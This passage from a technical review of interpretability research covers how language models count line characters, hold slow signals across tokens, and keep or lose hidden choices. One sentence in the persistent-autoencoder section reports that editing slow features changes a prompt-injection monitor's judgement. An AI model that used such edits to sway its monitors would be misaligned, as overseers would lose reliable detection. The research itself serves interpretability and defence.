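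Haiku's late layers represent the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some of the errors occurred where Haiku predicted the wrong word.

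### How the model makes the count

The simplest way for an attention head to count characters is to start with all its attention on the last line break and move a fixed share α to each token that follows. If the line break contributes nothing and each token contributes a vector proportional to its length, the head's output is α times the number of characters in the line. With α = 0.02, a line of 30 tokens and 130 characters would give an output of 2.6. This head could handle at most 50 tokens, because by then all its attention would have moved off the line break.

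Haiku's heads are less exact and share the computation. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the line break, which serves as its "sink". It then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum number that Gurnee and colleagues call its receptive field. Later layers can roughly infer the number of tokens in the line from the attention left on the line break, and the head converts this number into a character count using an average token length of about 4.

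Take an illustrative head with a sink of 8 tokens, a reach of 16 and an average of 4 characters per token. While it attends only to the line break, it writes an estimate near 8 × 4 = 32 characters. Once its attention has left the line break completely, the line must have at least 8 + 16 = 24 tokens, and the estimate is near 96. If attention moves at a steady rate in between, the outputs are:

| Tokens since the line break | Attention on the line break | Head's estimate | Count at 4 characters per token |
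|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 32 | 16 |
| 8 | 100% | 32 | 32 |
| 12 | 75% | 48 | 48 |
| 16 | 50% | 64 | 64 |
| 24 | 0% | 96 | 96 |
| 30 | 0% | 96 | 120 |

This head is accurate between 8 and 24 tokens, and its output stays constant outside that range. Heads with shorter and longer sinks cover the rest of the line. Each head writes in its own direction, so their combined output bends where one head's output stops changing and the next head's starts. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight ray, and these outputs add up to the curve.

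Heads also correct for token length. One head that Gurnee and colleagues examined in detail attends to the line break for about the first 4 tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous 4 to 8 tokens. While it attends to the line break, it raises the representation of counts from 5 to 20 and lowers that of counts from 30 to 80. When none of its attention is on the line break, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about 8 tokens of 5 characters each, including spaces. It shifts this estimate towards 10 to 35 if the tokens it attends to have fewer than 4 characters, and upwards if they have 5 or more.

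Together, the five most important heads in the first layer estimated the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. The heads in the second layer repeat the procedure but also use the first layer's estimates. Gurnee and colleagues left out the feedforward parts of the layers because attention affected the count four times as much, so their detailed account of the mechanism is incomplete.

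### Rebuilding the count at every token

A plot of the count over a text would look like the activity of an integrator that adds the length of each new token to a running total and resets at each line break. If Haiku computed the count by passing this total from one token to the next, each addition would need a deeper layer, which is the limit that Mozer and colleagues describe. At about 4.5 characters per token, a line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens and would need about 33 layers. But the count is already accurate after two layers, so the model can't have built it up one token at a time.

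The first-layer heads read only the tokens themselves, since no earlier layer has computed a count. They therefore make a fresh estimate at each new token from the stored text since the last line break. The second layer can use the estimates at earlier tokens, so part of a count passes between tokens, but only over one such step. Haiku mostly recalculates the character count at each token, as the navigator does when adding up the logbook again to find the bearing, so the count is a recomputed variable.

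Haiku's mistakes alone wouldn't distinguish it from an integrator. If Haiku misjudges the length of an odd token, its count will be wrong for the rest of the line, because it uses that token again to compute the count at every later token. An integrator would make the same lasting error after misjudging the token once. Changing the count directly would distinguish them, because Haiku would still compute its first estimates at later tokens from the unchanged text, and only the later refinements could carry some of the change forward. The count-substitution experiment did not test this, because it examined only the next token.

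The model handles line width differently. It computes the number of characters between two line breaks and stores it at the second one, where boundary heads can read it throughout the next line without recalculating it from every earlier word. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Haiku combines the widths of several lines. It might use the longest width or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

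Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, tested such a summary directly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave the model two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters) and had it predict where a third would end. At the closing mark of each of the first two strings, they replaced the activations with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, even though the longer strings were still in its context. It must have relied on the length stored at the closing marks, since counting the original strings again would have given the longer length.

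The same study found three attention heads that count down to a target length, whether the prompt states the length or only implies it. For example, when the model had to write a sentence of exactly ten words, one head was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end. The three heads' keys and queries lie on aligned curves, as in Haiku's boundary heads.

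Because the mechanism relies on stored marks, it is also easy to disrupt. The characters "@@" separate sections in listings of changes to source code, and some of Haiku's counting heads attend to them as they would to a line break. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads divided their attention between "@@" and the real line break, and Haiku no longer predicted a new line reliably. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The most disruptive pairs came mainly from code or were used as separators, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to be more disruptive. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, which predicted where the model would fail.

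### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to the place cells of an animal on a straight track, because each feature responds to a limited range of positions. They compare the features that detect the approaching end of a line to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall. In both cases, a family of units with overlapping ranges covers all possible values. The count features' ranges also widen as the count grows, which resembles the way brains represent larger numbers less precisely.

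The two systems have similar tuning, but this is little evidence of how either one keeps track of position. The simulated points on a sphere formed the same kind of rippled curve, and the simulation involved no counting. Overlapping ranges are a sensible way to represent a continuous quantity with limited capacity, wherever the quantity comes from. The wider ranges at high counts don't identify the mechanism either, because an integrator's errors would also build up along the line.

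A fly walking in the dark has no record of its past turns, so its heading persists only if the circuit maintains it. Haiku, by contrast, has every token of the line in its cache. Removing those tokens would be the closest equivalent of darkness, but the first-layer heads would then have nothing to count. Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels suggestive and acknowledge that they are imperfect.

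### Open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic can't check these findings on it directly. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same count in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

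| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across four sizes | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across the family | 0.49 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

The basic finding held in several model families. In the stronger models, the average states for successive counts formed a smooth, ordered curve, and individual sparse features responded to limited ranges of counts. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of line breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that performance depends more on the amount of formatted text in a model's training data than on the model's size.

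The probe scores are a poor guide to performance. The two Pythia models had almost equal scores, but the larger one predicted nearly twice as many line breaks. Gemma-3-4B belongs to a family that did well on the task, yet its count was hard to read with a linear probe. A model may represent a count before it can use it, and a linear probe may poorly capture a count that the model does use.

The results also differed from Haiku's. The best probe did not come from the first two layers in any of the seven models with probe results, and no model reached Haiku's R² of 0.985. The curve was also simpler, with three components capturing 94% to 98% of the variance of the averages in all the models except GPT-2, whereas Haiku's curve needed six for 95%. The data may explain part of this, since Haiku's text had many widths and the replication used only one.

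The single width causes another difficulty. Sinii and Balagansky fitted a rotation to the first two components and found that the curve would complete a full turn in about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. This is so close to the wrapping width of 150 that the period may only reflect the range of counts in the data. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same period in Llama-3.1-8B, then extended the range to 300 characters. The curve did not make a second turn in the three dimensions they had fitted. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance of individual states for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, so the curve does not keep turning at a steady rate as the count increases.

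Sinii and Balagansky's evidence was correlational, but Todd and colleagues also intervened by deleting the three main components of the count curve at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. For lines of 150 characters, the average distance between the predicted and correct line breaks rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random directions had almost no effect. Deleting the three directions in which their probes found a helix also had almost no effect, at least for widths up to 150, so a probe can find a count in directions that contribute little to the model's line-break predictions.

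They then trained a small set of added weights to move the model's states closer to an ideal helix, without training on line breaks. Across widths up to 300, this reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6. The exact shape seems to matter only a little, because training the states to represent the count along a straight line reduced the error to 8.4.

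Todd and colleagues also copied only the improved helix into the original model, and the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the training's benefit must have come from changes outside those three dimensions, so a cleaner curve alone is not enough to make the model count better.

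## Measuring how long information persists across tokens

Researchers could look for the character count because they already knew its value at every token. When they have no variable in mind, they can search a model's activations for signals that change slowly from one token to the next. PCA is poorly suited to this because it ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a large variation may last only one token.

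### Ranking directions by persistence

The autocorrelation of a signal is its correlation with its own value k steps later. For a signal y with a mean of zero,

ρ(k) = E[y(t) y(t+k)] / E[y(t)²]

As before, the timescale is the lag at which ρ falls to a stated level, such as 0.37.

Suppose a network's state consists of two independent signals, each along its own axis. Signal a takes a new random value at every token and has a variance of 9. Signal b has a variance of 1 and keeps 98% of its value from one token to the next, with a little added noise. PCA ranks signal a first because it accounts for 90% of the total variance, even though it has no autocorrelation. The autocorrelation of signal b is still 0.82 after ten tokens and takes about 50 tokens to fall to 0.37.

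A direction halfway between the two axes also contains b, but a supplies 90% of its variance. Its autocorrelation is therefore only about 0.1 after one token, which gives it a timescale of 1. Most randomly chosen directions would have similarly short timescales, so measuring them can't rule out slow signals in a network.

Time-lagged component analysis looks for the direction w with the highest autocorrelation. Let C₀ be the covariance of the state with itself at the same token, and C_k its covariance with the state k tokens later. The method maximises

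ρ(w) = wᵀC_k w / wᵀC₀ w

The numerator is large for directions whose present value predicts their later value, and the denominator keeps a direction from scoring high only because its variance is large. At a lag of ten tokens, a's axis scores 0, the halfway direction 0.08 and b's axis 0.82. The highest-scoring directions are solutions of C_k w = ρC₀w, which standard software finds quickly. Researchers usually combine several lags. They also add a small constant to C₀, because a direction with almost no variance could otherwise get a high score by chance. The timescales need to be measured on texts that were not used to find the directions.

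### A slow subspace in Gemma

In a preliminary experiment described on an online forum in 2026, a researcher applied this method to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using layer 12 activations on 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. The 90th-percentile timescale was 17 tokens for 256 time-lagged directions, compared with 1 token for both 256 principal components and 512 random directions. When the researcher shuffled the token positions within each document, the timescale for the time-lagged directions fell to 1 token, so the persistence depended on token order as well as on which tokens a document contained.

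About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the timescale above the random level. They span a subspace that is slow throughout. In a sample of 512 random directions within it, the median timescale was 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for random directions within the space of the first 31 principal components. Persistence still varied widely, with a timescale of 492 tokens for the slowest direction and a median of 14 for random mixtures of the 15 fastest.

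The relation to PCA is less simple than in the two-signal example. The first 31 principal components contain only 9% of the slow subspace, and every component, on its own, changes quickly across tokens. Yet removing the leading principal components destroyed persistence almost as completely as removing the slow directions. Removing 256 random directions hardly affected it.

Both results are possible if slow signals are spread thinly over many components. Suppose ten principal components each owe a tenth of their variance to the same slow signal and the rest to fast signals that cancel when the components are added together. Each component then has an autocorrelation of at most 0.1, but their sum contains only the slow signal. The components can still be uncorrelated at any one token, as PCA requires, because the slow signal gives each pair a positive correlation and the fast signals give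 it an equal negative one. The slow signal can therefore be detected only by comparing different components at different times.

To see what the slow directions represent, the researcher looked for long stretches of text with unusually high values along them. A typical direction in the slow subspace had such stretches in 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for a typical direction among the first 31 principal components. The stretches mostly shared a style, subject area, page layout or source template, and some contained artifacts left by web-scraping software. The researcher concluded that on this kind of text the subspace mainly tracks document type, and found no clear evidence of variables that the model updates as it reasons.

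The timescale estimate first subtracts each document's average. If a quantity stayed constant throughout a document, only noise would remain, and its timescale would look short. The directions identified as slow must therefore vary within documents, perhaps where an article gives way to a privacy notice. This makes the method better at finding slow changes than at finding constant quantities.

The experiment covered one model, one layer and one collection of text. The slow directions overlapped unusually strongly with the directions in which attention heads write. This makes sense because only attention moves information between tokens, but the overlap does not show that attention maintains the signals. The researcher expects other models to have a slow subspace too, with an orientation that depends on the text, but has not yet tested this.

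### Persistence across layers

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the persistence of the whole state at once and compared it across layers. They centred and rescaled the activation φ at each position and computed

c(τ) = E[φ(T−τ) · φ(T)]

where T is the last token and τ is the lag. This adds up the contributions of all directions, so large fast signals can drown out small slow ones. In the two-signal example, it would be only 0.08 after ten tokens. It also misses any variable that a model encodes in different directions at different positions, as Cagnetta and Acevedo point out.

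They first used artificial data for which they knew every hidden variable. A single symbol generates a pair of symbols by fixed rules, each of those generates another pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. The hidden variables form a tree, and those near the top govern long stretches of the sequence. They trained a five-layer transformer on this language until its predictions were close to the best possible, then used regression to measure how much of each activation encoded each variable.

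Deeper layers encoded higher levels of the tree, and their autocorrelation lasted longer. One variable generates tokens 17 to 24, so the model can't fully identify it until token 24. In layer 3, this variable accounted for 90% of the activation's variance at token 24, 79% at token 25 and 2.6% at token 31. The layer's autocorrelation, measured back from token 31, stayed high up to a lag of 7 tokens. It then fell by a factor of 24 at a lag of 8, which compares token 31 with token 23, before the variable is known. Smaller steps at shorter lags matched variables lower in the tree. In the layers whose autocorrelation had this staircase shape, persistent codes for the known variables accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation over the first seven lags. The steps appeared one at a time during training, as the model learned successive levels of the tree.

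Cagnetta and Acevedo then measured five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters and found that autocorrelation generally grew with depth in all of them. The hidden variables behind ordinary text are unknown, so they used sparse autoencoder features instead and counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active. These runs also grew longer with depth but remained short. In Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to at most 1.8, even though it included only the 1,000 most active features in each layer. After shuffling, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so how often the features are active cannot explain most of the growth.

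Much of the long flat tail in the autocorrelation came from the average activation of each text, which is common to all its tokens but differs between, for example, a legal document and a recipe. When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted this average, the autocorrelation increased with depth only through the first half of the network, then levelled off. The claim that persistence grows with depth therefore holds for the full activation, but not for the part that varies within a text.

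They also removed persistent features from the activations. Removing one lowered the autocorrelation during the feature's active run by 3% to 13%, depending on the model, and removing every active feature lowered it by 44% to 68%. Removing a briefly active feature changed the autocorrelation by less than 1%. This confirms that persistent features contribute to the autocorrelation. However, they used recorded activations without rerunning the rest of the model, so the results don't show whether later tokens depend on those features.

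### Persistent words in the middle layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a different pattern with depth in Anthropic's Claude models. Their Jacobian lens identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. They calculated how a small change in the activation at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones, then averaged these Jacobians over 1,000 texts. Applying the average to an activation gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

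They then measured how often the highest-scoring word was the same at nearby positions and compared this with a shuffled baseline. Agreement was close to chance in roughly the first third of the layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance again near the output. Cagnetta and Acevedo consider this compatible with the levelling-off in their own results once they subtracted each text's average. The late fall makes sense because the final layers have to represent the next word, which usually changes at every token.

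In lists of words, this persistence ended with a change of category, not with the passage of tokens alone. When the model read 20 animals followed by 20 words from another category, animal words stayed near the top of the lens's output throughout the first block and disappeared within a few words of the change. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the lens's top 25 at any time.

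Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying such content from one token to another. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that seemed best at this, judging by their weights. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words remained, compared with 86% after switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. This experiment changed the running model, unlike the removal of features from recorded activations. It shows that these words persist partly because information passes between tokens.

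### Three sparse autoencoders that take time into account

An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs each token's activation separately, ignoring token order. Three recent designs use the order, but differ in what determines which features change slowly across tokens.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for slow information before training begins. These features must reconstruct as much of the activation as they can, and the remaining 80% help with what is left over. An extra term in the training objective encourages the slow features to be similar at adjacent tokens. For N pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts, it is

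L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp s(zᵢ(t), zᵢ(t−1)) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ(t), zⱼ(t−1))]

Here z is the list of slow features and s is the cosine similarity. The numerator rewards similarity to the preceding token of the same text, while the denominator penalises similarity to tokens from other texts. Without the denominator, the slow features could satisfy the objective by being identical at every token. The full version adds a second term with the two tokens exchanged.

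In Gemma-2-2B, the slow features changed about a third less abruptly than the corresponding features of an autoencoder without this term (a score of 0.10 against 0.15). Both autoencoders explained 75% of the activations' variance. The new features were also better at identifying a text's subject and which exam question a token came from. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour made individual questions even easier to identify, but parts of speech harder. The training objective therefore partly determines how slow the features are and what they represent.

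Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, begin with the observation that up to 80% of the variance of an activation lies within the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. Some overlap is inevitable, because 500 arbitrary vectors already span more than a fifth of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, but language clearly adds a lot. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation x into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

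x(t) ≈ D z_p(t) + D z_n(t)

D is a shared dictionary of directions. An attention layer calculates the predicted code z_p from earlier activations, with weights that depend on the current activation. A standard sparse autoencoder then encodes what remains as z_n. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features in z_n, with no such penalty on z_p.

The predicted part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length, but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. The new part explained about 65%. The two measures differ because length includes the average, which variance subtracts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted code's similarity to the slowly changing half of the activations was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary autoencoders.

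The predicted code also divided stories into their successive events. In another test, the model read a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were everyday words, and the predicted code reproduced the layout of the graph. Replacing the code for the last word with that of another node changed the model's predictions to match the graph for four of nine target nodes. None of the other codes allowed such edits. The method worked less well deep in a Llama model, where the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that no longer helps predict the next word.

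Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training choose a timescale for every feature. An encoder gives feature j an activation a at the current token, and the feature's state h follows

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from h. If λ_j is near 0, the feature depends mainly on the current token. If λ_j is 0.99, a burst of activity fades with a time constant of about 100 tokens. Training raises λ_j only if retaining past activity improves the reconstruction.

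Most features became fast, and a few were slow. The slowest 1%, about 164 features, identified the current subject nearly as well as features the researchers had selected using subject labels. In another test, the slow features still indicated a prompt injection, or hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, long after it appeared in the text. Changing these features also changed the judgement of a model monitoring for such attacks. The design adds only about 16,000 parameters to an ordinary autoencoder, compared with about a billion for Temporal Feature Analysis at the same dictionary size. Luo and colleagues also found that it reconstructed activations more accurately on an equal budget.

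| Method | What makes a feature slow | Does the tool have its own memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sparse Autoencoder | Researchers reserve 20% of the features and train them to match adjacent tokens | No |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | An attention layer can predict it from earlier activations | Yes, all earlier activations in the text |
| Persistent Sparse Autoencoder | Training finds that a high λ improves reconstruction | Yes, a fading sum of past activity |

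The last column matters for finding memory in the model. A weighted average of past activations tends to change slowly whatever the model is doing, so the smoothness of the predicted code in Temporal Feature Analysis is partly built in. So is the smoothness of a persistent feature with λ = 0.99, because its state can move only 1% of the way towards its current activation at each token. Training still favours slow signals in the Temporal Sparse Autoencoder, but its encoder takes one activation at a time, so anything it detects must be present in the model's state at that token.

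### Held, recomputed or still in the text

A transformer layer can't sustain a slow signal the way the fly's compass sustains its bump. Since a value can pass to a later token only by moving to a deeper layer, layer 12 has to rebuild its signal at every token from information lower layers have stored.

Averaging alone can make such a rebuilt signal change slowly. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far, and the tokens are random and unrelated. The correlation between its output after m tokens and after n tokens, with m smaller than n, is √(m/n). Between tokens 900 and 1,000 it is 0.95, even though the text has no structure. Cagnetta and Acevedo saw a version of this effect in their transformer before training. Its autocorrelation was the same at all lags and grew from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth, because its attention was nearly uniform. Training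 removed almost all of this effect.

If a model that keeps a slowly changing average reads the words in shuffled order, it computes a new average that changes just as slowly. Shuffling the recorded activations instead destroys the slow average, which can easily make its slowness seem to depend on word order.

The text itself may also change slowly. Suppose a text alternates between two subjects, with a 1% chance of switching at each token. If every word reveals the subject, the output of a detector that responds only to the current word will have an autocorrelation of 0.98 after one token and 0.82 after ten. Signal b in the earlier example has the same autocorrelation, but this detector has no memory. The document types in Gemma's slow subspace could arise this way, since words throughout a privacy notice identify it as one.

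The artificial language rules out this last explanation for at least one variable. Tokens 25 to 31 do not determine the variable behind tokens 17 to 24, yet layer 3 still encodes that variable at those later tokens, so the layer must get the value from earlier positions. It could combine two summaries stored by layer 2, one at token 20 covering tokens 17 to 20 and one at token 24 covering tokens 21 to 24. The model would then be recomputing the variable from stored summaries rather than from the original tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo did not trace which stored activations the layer uses.

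For ordinary text, the best available evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who built artificial documents by joining unrelated sentences from different sources. After a feature had been active, activity along its direction faded faster in these documents than in natural ones. Some of the persistence in natural text must therefore depend on later sentences staying on the subject. Those sentences might supply the information again, or they might not displace what the model has already stored.

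Bhalla and colleagues found the opposite in one example, where they joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Most slow features switched on or off at the joins, but a few stayed active in later, unrelated passages. Since the encoder has no memory of its own, the model's state at those later tokens must still have contained something from the earlier passages. However, the earlier passages were still in the cache, so the model could have been reading them again at every token.

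## Intervention tests on ordinary transformers

To rule out rereading from the cache, experimenters can use a value that never appears in the text, or change the activations themselves.

### A number that nobody wrote down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it. A fixed reply confirmed that the model had done so. They then asked whether the number was i, running 200 separate conversations for each value of i.

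Suppose the model settles on a number x before the question and answers honestly. It then answers "yes" exactly when i = x, so

Σᵢ P(yes | i) = Σᵢ P(x = i) = 1

The sum was below 0.05 in 11 of the 17 models, which means they denied almost every number. It ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 in the other six. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but this seems to be a coincidence, because the same model scored 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty.

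The argument assumes that the model has chosen a number, that the choice doesn't depend on the question, and that the answers are honest. A sum of 0 shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which. A model that had stored a 4 but was strongly biased toward answering "no" would also score 0. A sum of 1 is even weaker evidence, since a model with no memory would score 1 by always accepting 7 and rejecting everything else. GPT-4o came close to this with less random sampling, accepting 7 about 90% of the time and scoring 0.985.

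Because the reply was fixed, the text before the question was the same in every trial. A transformer computes the same cache from the same text, apart from rounding, so any number stored in the cache must have been the same in all 200 trials. At the normal sampling setting, GPT-4o accepted 7 in 60.5% of trials, 6 in 20% and 8 in 12.5%. That spread can't come from different stored choices, so it must come from sampling the answer.

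In the second experiment, two versions of GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. Huang and colleagues counted the questions until no object on their list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. They also gave GPT-4o extra help:

| Help given to GPT-4o | Average questions before a contradiction | Games without a contradiction |
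|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings of the objects | 55.3 | 3.0% |
| The chosen object, repeated at each step | 68.3 | 21.0% |
| Both | 87.8 | 27.5% |

With the object and the rankings both in the text, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so a model that remembered its object perfectly would probably have failed nearly as often. This seems to count against Huang and colleagues' interpretation of the table's last row, which they take as confirmation that the main difficulty is remembering the object.

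The third experiment adapted a magic trick. The model is asked to think of four numbers, repeat the list to make eight, and then move and remove numbers as instructed. One number is set aside, and if every step is done correctly, the last one left always matches it. Nine of the 11 models that answered directly got a match in at most 8 of 150 trials. Llama-3.1-8B got 20 matches and Llama-3.1-405B got 39.

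Models that reason in writing did much better, with 145 matches for o3-mini and all 150 for DeepSeek-R1. But the earlier replies were again fixed text, so these models could invent four numbers at the end and work through the instructions in their written reasoning. The matches therefore show that the models can do the calculation, but don't establish that they had held any numbers.

### Asking for the secret after every turn

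In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for a stored choice. A model secretly picked one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had picked, so the question wouldn't affect the original conversation.

GPT-4o changed the number it named as its choice in 43% of turns, yet the researchers' checks found no contradictions in its answers. With objects instead of numbers, it changed its choice in 23% of turns. Almost every game included at least one change, whichever model was playing.

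They also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its stated choice stable. The rate of change fell from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Training it only to give the same answer when asked reduced contradictions to 14% of games, but the choice still changed in 32% of turns. If one stored value had determined both the stated choice and the answers, the two measures should have improved together.

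These results make it unlikely that the tested models selected a value and then used it to answer. They don't rule out a stored value that does not affect the answers. To find one, researchers would have to decode a candidate from the activations, change it, and see whether the answers change.

### Facts that the model gathers when asked

Models may also work without keeping a running value when the text contains everything they need. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, then instructions to add, remove or move objects, and finally a request for the contents of one box.

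Linear probes trained on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the final token could tell whether an object was in the box in question almost 90% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. The model therefore seems to gather the relevant facts once the text specifies a box, rather than updating a complete record of the boxes' contents as it processes the text.

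Tang and colleagues found that the earlier contents of the box were not easiest to decode in earlier layers. They should have been if the model worked through the changes in order at the final token, one layer after another. The model also suppresses an object's name everywhere when the object is removed, not just for the box it left. The researchers predicted errors from this shortcut and then confirmed them. Linear probes could miss a representation of the boxes that is encoded nonlinearly, but these errors are separate evidence that the model doesn't maintain one.

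### Moods and personas

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting mood in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a direction for each of 171 emotions by averaging activations over stories about that emotion. These directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current phrase, not a speaker's lasting mood.

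One test compared two versions of a user's message. The user said that a marriage had been going really well in one version and really badly in the other, then described an anniversary party in identical words. During the shared description, activations in early layers hardly differed between the versions. Those in late layers differed slightly, and the difference became much larger at the marker that opens the model's reply. Information about the earlier mood was therefore available throughout, but the model used it mainly when computing its reply.

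Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, including when the speaker didn't express it. On held-out dialogues, it chose the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue. On ordinary documents it responded weakly, and its strongest responses were to passages with little emotional content. They conclude that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model either encodes it nonlinearly or leaves it in the keys and values, from which attention can retrieve it.

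Experiments on personas give a similar result. *As X, Do Y* (2026) replaced a long persona description with the words "a thoughtful person", then inserted the activation that the full description would have produced at the last token of the prompt. The test compared the model's predictions for the next ten tokens with those it made from the full description. The insertion reduced the median difference only from 3.05 to 2.64, so the model must keep attending to the description as it generates text. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that the direction encoding a persona changes sharply just after the attention step in one layer, as would happen if attention retrieved the persona again at each token.

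### The same words with a different cache

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, stress how much information this retrieval can carry from one token to the next. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Normally, though, everything those links carry is determined by the text.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, broke this connection between text and cache. They used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. Their vector pointed from negative feelings towards positive ones. A model first wrote short passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", with no steering. The researchers then fed the same text through the model again and steered it only during the passages about one zone. With steering off,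 they asked the model to choose a zone and measured

m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

The words are the same with the steered and unsteered caches, so the difference in m between them isolates the cache's effect. Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, negative steering made it avoid that zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Five of the seven models showed this clearly. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

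The cache can therefore store something that the text doesn't contain, and the model can act on it later. This falls short of a persistent mood, because the model can read the altered entries directly when it chooses. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an edit lasts only if it changes keys or values that later steps read. Berg and Kaiser also found about the same effect when the model predicted the choice of someone who had never visited either zone. The model seems to have recorded that one zone was pleasant rather than that it had felt good there.

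### Adding a state that passes between tokens

Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, changes the transformer so that it has a state to carry. Each layer saves its output C at one token and blends it into its calculation at the next:

h̃(t) = (1 − α) h(t) + α C(t−1)

C(t) = h̃(t) + FFN(h̃(t))

Here h is the layer's activation after attention, FFN is the layer's feedforward network, and C is rescaled before blending. Each dimension has its own learned α. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the saved state takes up 651 kilobytes, however long the text is.

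The new path lets a layer pass its result to the same layer at the next token, so a running total no longer has to move to a deeper layer with every update. But this doesn't guarantee a long memory. After training, α was only about 0.03. If we ignore the rescaling and the feedforward network did nothing to restore the saved value, 3% of it would remain after one token and 0.09% after two. To hold a value, the network would have to amplify it about thirtyfold at every token.

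Aviss trained the model on about 6,600 school mathematics problems and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model scored 61.1%, about 15 points more than a standard model with matching training. But this score assumes an oracle picks the best number of passes per token, from one to four, for each question. Four chances help a lot on a multiple-choice test, since four independent random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 68% of the time. The score also doesn't measure how long any value lasts, so the number-guessing game would be a useful test for this design.

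### Pushes that fade across layers

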